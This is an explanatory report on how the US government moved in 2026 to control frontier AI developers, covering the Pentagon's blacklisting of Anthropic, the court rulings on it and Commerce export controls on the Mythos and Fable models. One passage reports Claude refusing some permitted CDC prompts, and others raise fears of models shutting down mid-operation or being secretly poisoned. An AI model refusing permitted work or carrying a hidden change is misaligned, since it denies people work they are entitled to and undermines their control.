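# Warning signs that a government is moving to control a frontier AI developer

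## What it means for a government to take control of an AI developer

A government controls an artificial intelligence (AI) developer when the government, rather than the company, decides matters such as who may use a model, for what purpose and from what date. Public ownership is one way to gain that control, but in 2026 the United States government mostly used other means with the companies that build the most capable models. It pressed for new contract terms, applied export controls and asked for product launches to be delayed. Observers disagree over whether these moves are a de facto takeover or ordinary supervision of a risky technology.

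Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest capability available. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from a left-leaning Washington think tank, defines a frontier model by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so the threshold rises each time someone builds a stronger one. According to the article, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead in the United States. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also develop frontier models, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

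Private companies build the strongest models, so a ministry or spy agency that wants one has few sellers to choose from. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute think tank, says that in July 2025 Anthropic became the first frontier developer with permission to run its models on classified US networks. By June 2026, according to the analyst Paul Triolo in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and Anthropic engineers worked inside the agency. The companies in turn need the government's help with chips, electricity, permits and access to foreign markets. Triolo adds that Anthropic weakened its case for independence when it judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. A developer that makes that judgment concedes that some models are too consequential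 for an ordinary product launch, and officials can use that concession to argue for control.

### The US bodies involved

The Defense Department, which executive orders now call the Department of War, is a large customer for AI models and negotiates over how it may use them. The events of 2026 began with its dispute with Anthropic over those uses. The Commerce Department administers export controls, which let it restrict who receives a technology, and houses the government's civilian testing centre for AI.

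The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. President Trump gave it a new role on June 2, 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of a model's skill at cyberattack and defence, and the NSA director determines which models count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body. The director must first consult several officials, including the National Cyber Director, whose White House office also helps design a voluntary arrangement for reviewing models before release. The Treasury leads a separate clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

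The testing centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the autumn of 2026. On September 29 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The Commerce Department adopted the change in its communications, and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The official page of NIST, the standards institute that runs it, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists its tasks as voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Nothing in that list allows the centre to stop a release. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's,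 and reports that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

In October, Trump placed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, above these bodies to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, critical infrastructure and civil society groups. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead it (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The federal agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity had no visible part in it, according to Geller (2026) in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*.

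Congress and the courts matter mainly because the executive cannot take some steps alone. According to an analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security, a compulsory licensing system for AI models would need existing or new statutory authority, and courts would quickly block it otherwise. Trump's order cites no such authority and disclaims any mandatory licensing. Senators Cantwell and Rounds have asked for more, urging the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. The Cairo Review essay describes that phrase as an early sign of contingency planning rather than immediate policy.

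### Decision rights, control and ownership

A decision right is the power to decide one question about a model. A developer starts out with nearly all of these rights, and a government can acquire them one at a time.

| Decision right | Question it settles | Example of a government lever |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | What may a customer do with the model? | A contract term, or a licence for each type of use |
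| Customers | Who may have the model, and how early? | A list of approved customers |
| Release dates | When may the public use it? | A review before release |
| Research | What may the company train, study or publish? | Approval of large training runs; classification of findings |
| Staff | Who may work on the model or lead the company? | Security clearances, travel limits, approval of executives |
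| Ownership | Who holds the shares and appoints the board? | A purchase of shares, or a golden share |

Ownership and control are easy to confuse because a company's owners normally hold all these rights together. But a government can have one without the other. A state with a small, ordinary shareholding may have no say over a release date, while an official with licensing power can set that date without owning a share. A golden share is a small shareholding that carries special rights, such as a veto or a board seat. In June 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly discussing stakes in OpenAI and other developers (Zhang, 2026, *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*). How much control any such stake gave the government would depend on the rights attached to the shares.

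China controls its AI companies on a large scale while leaving them privately owned. It does this through model registration, procurement, data rules and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review essay calls this "state steering" and argues that a government with so many tools has little need to seize the companies, and that seizing them could drive away the engineers who make them valuable.

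Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which organizations received their newest models early, through the programmes Project Glasswing and Daybreak. In July 2026, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* that the administration had begun to make that choice. It did so without buying shares or replacing managers. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and a White House official denied that the administration approves releases, but the report is consistent with published policy. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to "collaborate" with the government in selecting early users, and the government can turn such an invitation into an instruction without changing the order's text.

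### Two models of gradual control

In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke described a process they called soft nationalization, in which the US government keeps adding controls over frontier developers while leaving them in private hands. They were arguing against Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that the government would merge the companies into a single state project modeled on the Manhattan Project. They listed thirteen sets of policy levers, covering management, operations, security and finance, and most sets include options from light to heavy. Oversight options range from monitoring data to inspections to permanent government liaisons inside the company, and management options range from advisers to officials who approve or appoint executives. The list includes a full buyout, but Cheng and Katzke expected the government to stop short of one.

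They imagined a government choosing a combination of measures to suit the threat. If foreign states began hiring away top researchers, it might limit travel and install liaisons. After a Chinese breakthrough in autonomous weapons, it would require security clearances, control the export of research and take seats on company boards. It would buy a company outright only in their most extreme scenario, where a biotech company's AI technique makes targeted viruses easy to design.

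Their case against full nationalization is that officials would fear losing the technical lead that competition produces, that the companies are enormous and their AI work is hard to separate from the rest of their business, and that milder measures would probably satisfy the government's security concerns with fewer drawbacks. One early reader objected that this reasoning treats AI as a normal technology, and that a government that truly feared superintelligence would find its way around the legal and financial obstacles. They replied that such a government would still want control over particular uses, but that ownership might add little to that control. Which side is right depends on how alarmed officials become and how much they then want to decide, neither of which the model predicts.

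Another criticism was that government contracts and light oversight are common across American industry, and nobody calls those industries nationalized. The model's defenders conceded this for many individual levers. That makes the model less useful as a warning system, since a count of levers pulled would include much normal government business.

The Cairo Review essay arranges similar measures in a sequence. The opening stage is visibility: the government learns what the companies are building, through reporting duties, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. Next comes conditional permission, when officials gain a say over high-risk capabilities, restrict some releases and require checks on users. The last stage is operational integration, in which companies run classified development work, depend on defence contracts and give the state priority in a crisis. Triolo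 regards formal nationalization as a serious option only after these stages disappoint the government, or after a disaster. He names four triggers that could speed the process up:

- a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold
- a major training run or release that officials discover too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough

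He judged that the United States was not close to formal nationalization in June 2026, and that the contest had moved from who owns AI developers to who has authority over the release of their models.

Unlike a list of levers, the sequence gives an observer something to look for next, but events have not followed its order. In 2025, Anthropic's models were running on classified networks, a feature of the operational integration stage, while developers still submitted models for testing voluntarily. The stages are therefore better for describing different kinds of control than for predicting the order in which they will appear.

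### Subordination and its neighbours

Neither model identifies the point at which a company has lost the power to decide. This report calls that loss subordination, meaning a lasting transfer of one or more decision rights from the developer to the government against the developer's wishes, whether or not ownership changes. Three other relationships between a state and a company are more common and can resemble subordination.

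Ordinary regulation sets limits and lets the company make its own decisions within them. US safety officials crash-test cars, publish the results and set standards for every manufacturer, but a carmaker that meets the standards still chooses what to sell and when. Drug approval is closer to government control because officials decide whether each new medicine may go on sale. But Congress wrote that power into law, it applies to the whole industry, and a company can challenge a refusal in court.

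A customer's choice not to buy also leaves the developer's rights intact. In 2025 the Pentagon accepted Anthropic's ban on using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In early 2026 it asked to use them for any lawful military purpose, and Fried reports that Anthropic refused. If the Pentagon had then simply bought from another company, Anthropic would have lost revenue but kept its policy. Pressure that reaches a company's other customers goes beyond a choice not to buy.

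It is hard to tell from outside whether a developer is cooperating willingly. Companies can want government involvement for their own reasons. Anthropic offered to help the government defend against the dangers of Mythos, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money. The evidence to look for is what a company would lose by refusing. OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request in June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress reads the restrictions as an implicit threat to every developer. That is plausible, but the timing alone cannot establish why OpenAI agreed.

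### Four questions to ask of any move

Four questions help to separate subordination from these other relationships.

- Is it binding? A statute, a licence requirement or a signed contract binds a company, and a request on its face does not. A request gains force if another company has recently suffered for refusing one.
- Does it name one company? A rule for a whole industry suggests a policy, while an order against one developer may come out of a quarrel. The two motives can be impossible to tell apart. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article on the June export controls, argued that the government's bad relations with Anthropic obscured whether safety had motivated them.
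- Can a court or a lapsed contract undo it? A contract term ends with the contract, and a judge can suspend an unlawful order. A statute or a government shareholding lasts longer. Secrecy protects a measure too, since a company can hardly challenge rules that nobody has published.
- Does it transfer a decision right? The test is who will settle the same question next time. A fine may hurt a company badly and still leave every decision where it was.

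The most important question is whether a measure transfers control to the government, because even a harsh measure does not subordinate the developer without such a transfer. If it does transfer control, the prospects for reversal show whether the transfer is likely to last.

CNBC's report on early access shows how the answers can differ. No public order requires the companies to accept the government's choice of customers. The practice covers both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it does not single out one developer. A court would have little to examine, because the White House had still not released its framework for frontier models by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), and Executive Order 14409 creates no right that a company could enforce against the government. Yet if CNBC's sources are correct, the right to decide which customers get early access has passed from the companies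 to the government, a change that an observer watching only for laws and formal orders would have missed.

### Main events of 2026

The Center for American Progress gives the dates below for the export controls and for the two steps in the launch of GPT-5.6.

- February: The Defense Department and Anthropic are in open dispute over the permitted uses of Anthropic's models.
- April: Anthropic announces Mythos and gives it only to selected partners.
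- May 21: A planned signing of an AI order falls through because Trump dislikes the text, PBS reports.
- June 2: Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- June 12: The Commerce Department applies export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
- June 26: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.
- July 8: Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.
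- July 17: CNBC reports that the administration is choosing who gets early access to new models.
- August 3: The White House announces that its voluntary testing framework is final but does not publish it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.
- September: Trump asks leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact.
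- September 25: The White House wants US officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before British testers do, reports Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.
- September 29: Trump orders the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".
- October 4: Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force.
- October 14: News emerges of the letter from Senators Cantwell and Rounds on safety standards and independent testing.
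- November 8: The Associated Press reports that the White House has asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally.

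## Procurement threats and blacklisting

After Anthropic refused in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, the Trump administration excluded the company from military supply chains, told every federal agency to stop using its products and told defence contractors to end all business with it. These steps went beyond looking for another supplier, and two federal courts reached opposite conclusions about whether the Pentagon had unlawfully punished the company.

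### From contract to blacklist

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the dispute, based on mostly undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024, and the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. A Pentagon security agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

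Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and banned only mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two bans and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, whatever the developer's own policy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put the clause in every contract for AI services.

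Under the clause, the law rather than the developer's usage policy determines which uses are permitted, and the government's own lawyers are usually the first to interpret that law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objected that surveillance law predates what AI can do with data about Americans, so a use could be lawful and still amount to mass surveillance. He also objected that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets for weapons without a human. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

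Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable and did not suggest that its models were insecure. But he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

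Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude immediately, and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model.

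The formal paperwork came after the announcement. Michael's four-page memorandum on the risk is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed his determination on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department's components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days.

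### The two supply-chain laws

A supply-chain-risk designation is a government finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems. The designation bars the product from covered government work. Hegseth made his designation under two statutes. The legal publication Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either statute.

Congress wrote the older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared in 2010 that a globalized technology industry left military networks open to attack. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. The defense secretary may exclude a risky supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems and from technology that other companies supply for them. These systems include those used for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces. Before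 excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered.

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) has a similar definition, but it uses "otherwise manipulate" where section 3252 uses "otherwise subvert", and the FASCSA phrase later decided the appeal. The wording appears in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic. According to Lawfare, FASCSA allows exclusion from potentially all federal contracts, while section 3252 covers only Defense Department contracts. Hegseth's FASCSA order, however, concerned only his department's supply chain.

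Challenges under FASCSA also go to a different court. A supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to file two cases, and it filed both on March 9.

Neither law gave Hegseth power over contractors' private business. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an article on the law firm Wiley's website, government lawyers told Judge Lin that the section 3252 designation still let contractors use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies. They said contractors could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

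The government eventually conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, but he never withdrew it, and his lawyers would not agree to an injunction against it. Law firms advised contractors to reconsider their ties with Anthropic. The advice was sensible even if the ban was void, because the Pentagon can punish a contractor by not hiring it again.

### How the courts divided

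Judge Lin suspended President Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation on March 26. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another vendor. She noted in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that Trump's order would stop even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

On August 27 the judge ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. Her evidence included Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The record contained no supply-chain concern from the two years the Pentagon had used Claude under the same two bans. Hegseth threatened a designation only after the dispute became public.

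Lin also found that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. The company learned the factual basis for its designation only after suing. In its opening brief to the appeals court, Anthropic (2026) says it received Hegseth's determination on March 19. The designation also failed under section 3252, because Congress had aimed that law at covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had not explained to Congress which milder measures he had considered. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the Pentagon's own rules assigned that task to the under secretary for intelligence.

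The government's account of the danger changed during the case. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before use. The government did not rebut this evidence, but argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

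The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of a court managing military procurement during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May 19 hearing.

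On September 25 Rao and Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the designation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the CCIA analysis, the majority held that to "manipulate" a product means only to operate or control it skilfully, and that to "deny" a function means to decline to allow it. On that reading a supplier's motive is irrelevant, so a developer that shapes how its model behaves and wants to rule out some of the customer's uses can be a supply-chain risk without meaning any harm. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim.

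Henderson concluded from the same statute and its legislative history that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable is a risk. Frazier (2026) likewise argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points where Congress's own statements lead to a different answer.

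The two judgments can partly coexist. Lin ruled on section 3252 and on two sweeping orders, while the D.C. Circuit ruled on a narrower exclusion under a law with broader wording. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government took this position in September, when it told the appeals court that the designations were distinct actions. But the courts disagree outright about motive. Hegseth made both designations on the same day and in the same dispute, yet Lin found retaliation and the D.C. Circuit found a reasonable judgment about security.

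| Measure | What it barred | Position after September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of February 27 | All federal use of Anthropic's products | Blocked by Judge Lin |
| Hegseth's order of February 27 | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | Blocked by Judge Lin |
| Section 3252 designation | Supply to the Pentagon's national security systems | Struck down by Judge Lin |
| FASCSA designation | Use of Claude in the Pentagon's supply chain | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit |

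Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's 2026 blog post *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*) and that Hegseth skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required. The case was still open in November. On November 20, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee that Anthropic wins.

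### The military's case and the company's

The Pentagon's argument is about who is responsible for a war. Congress sets the limits, an elected president commands within them, and voters can remove either. In its view, a supplier that adds its own limits takes part in those decisions without being accountable to anyone for the result. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of a mission-critical system reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders then cannot be sure the system will be available when they need it. He is at the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, and also filed a brief for the government.

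Three incidents lend some support to this worry. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. And in 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

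The CDC incident is the best evidence for Katsas's fear because the model refused the work and no contract term was involved. A model with similar training might refuse a military task that nobody had thought to test. But the CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The questioned operation is weaker evidence because the executive did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to it.

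Anthropic argues that refusing a contract term is not sabotage. It told the appeals court that Hegseth "did not uncover a plot to sabotage military systems", according to MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026). A saboteur conceals what he is doing, whereas Anthropic put its limits in a contract, explained them in writing and offered to help its replacement take over. Suppliers often restrict how customers may use their products. If the secretary can label a supplier a security risk whenever he thinks such a restriction is unreasonable, any contractor that bargains hard risks the same label.

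Lin was not persuaded by an argument the government could make, that AI is a special case because a developer can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. She wrote that many software vendors could hide a harmful change in an update, and that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic stood out because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

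The military's argument justifies asking for the clause and choosing another supplier if the developer refuses. It also gives some support to keeping Claude out of subcontractors' military products, since the Pentagon might otherwise depend on it indirectly. It does not justify a ban at agencies with no national security role, or an order to contractors about their private business. The government offered Lin no evidence that such broad measures were necessary.

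### What rivals accepted and what Anthropic lost

Hegseth's January instruction covered every AI contract, so other developers faced the same clause. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which suggests a technical safeguard in addition to the contract terms. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the issues. He was not a neutral judge, because his company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer.

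The exact terms of OpenAI's agreement matter for understanding the Pentagon's motives. If the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic, it opposed vendor vetoes less firmly than Hegseth claimed. If OpenAI accepted the clause without conditions, the Pentagon applied its policy consistently. Neither Amodei's memo nor Hegseth's remark that other vendors had raised no concerns establishes which happened. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

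The pressure on Anthropic did not subordinate the company, which lost a customer but kept the right to decide what its models may be used for. The effect on other developers may be larger, since they now know what could happen if they refuse. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and a group of 38 people who work in AI warned that the measures would discourage open debate about the technology's risks.

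Anthropic forecast that, unless a court intervened, the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The losses documented in Judge Lin's order are smaller. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

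The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Judge Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already in force. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic claimed it had already lost billions in business, but no independent figure confirms that.

### How to tell coercion from a lost contract

When a company loses a government contract and complains of persecution, the loss may have been an ordinary procurement decision. Four features of the Anthropic case help to distinguish persecution from ordinary procurement.

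Deadlines are ordinary in procurement, so the warning sign is how the government responds when one passes. An impatient buyer ends the talks. Hegseth instead threatened to blacklist the company, six days before the date on the Pentagon's risk memorandum. A risk assessment deserves little trust when it comes after the penalty it is supposed to justify.

The size of the penalty also matters. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, and the company estimated the potential damage at billions of dollars in a single year. Even if that estimate was several times too high, the threatened loss was far larger than the contract. Most of that loss would have been business from customers who had no part in the dispute.

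Pressure on third parties is the clearest of the four signs. A buyer who only wants a different product gains nothing by controlling whom its other suppliers deal with. Such pressure can be innocent if the government is keeping a distrusted component out of equipment it buys from someone else. One way to tell is to ask whether the third party's work touches the system at risk. Hegseth's order failed that test because it covered any commercial activity.

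The last sign is that a government keeps trying to buy a product it calls dangerous. Michael sent his "very close" email one day after Hegseth's determination. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, which the NSA and NASA were reportedly starting to use. The government could have argued that the danger lay in the contract terms and that better terms would have removed it. But its lawyers told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless of" the Pentagon's contractual rights. If they were right, the contract Michael was close to signing would not have made Claude safe. The six-month transition period is much weaker evidence, because the Pentagon could not replace a working system immediately.

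Some of these signs were visible at once because Trump and Hegseth announced the government-wide ban and the order to contractors on social media. The emails and the memorandum became public because Anthropic sued. A more discreet administration could let contracts lapse without explanation. The former chief executive of Qwest, a telephone company, said this happened to Qwest after it refused a surveillance request. The September ruling also makes an open threat more credible because, if it stands, a defense secretary can exclude a supplier under FASCSA without showing that the supplier meant harm.

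## Orders that restrict who may use a model or what may be studied

Anthropic could still offer its models to the public after the Pentagon blacklisted it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and issued a legal order that, for 18 days, gave it control over who could use Anthropic's two strongest models. Later in the year, the NSA reportedly made a private request to three developers to stop some of their research in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret.

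### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, who use it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models. The requirement applied in the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Within hours, the company had switched off both models for all customers worldwide. Its older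 models stayed available.

The government's reasons came out through the press. Nolan (2026) wrote in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had reportedly raised concerns about the model with senior officials, who also worried about unauthorized Chinese access. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. In it, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

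On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the letter followed daily talks and did not mention Fable 5. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

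Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did in return. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the behaviour that had alarmed officials. It also made four commitments to the government:

- earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release
- quick warnings about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
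- staff and computing power for joint security research
- work towards a shared, voluntary security standard for all frontier developers

It is unclear how far these commitments were a condition for lifting the order. Anthropic presents them as a mixture of existing work and its own new proposals. But Lutnick's June 26 letter easing the controls, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also mentions a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", which suggests a bargain. In his public announcement, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although Trump's June 2 order disclaims mandatory licensing.

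On June 30, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the American organizations that the government had approved. It said it was still coordinating with officials on access for its other partners, which it had chosen itself in April.

### How a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exporting goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS normally changes these rules in public, but it can act faster by sending an "is-informed" letter, in which it privately notifies a named company that it immediately needs an export licence for a specified item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to particular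 buyers in China, often before announcing a wider public rule.

The regulations also cover technology that never crosses a border. If a company in California shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India, known as a deemed export. Lutnick's letter covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreign nationals inside the United States.

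Anthropic therefore had to know each user's nationality, and it had no reliable way to check that in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many requests reach the model automatically through other companies' software, so a foreign contractor may be using the model through an American employer's account. With a few weeks' notice, Anthropic might have kept the service running for organizations it had checked, which is roughly how the June 26 exemption worked. Because the order took effect immediately, the company saw a complete shutdown as the only way to comply.

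Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the regulations also lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give this concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person worldwide.

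### Whether using a model is an export

Lawyers objected most to the idea that Anthropic exports something when a foreigner uses its model. The user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers learned in training and needed to run a copy, stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown points to three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring foreign remote access under export control. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such access.

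Commerce could answer that a determined user can extract much of a model's ability without seeing the weights, by collecting a huge number of its answers and training another model on them, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. Engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with great effort, yet the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule. BIS has also stated that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

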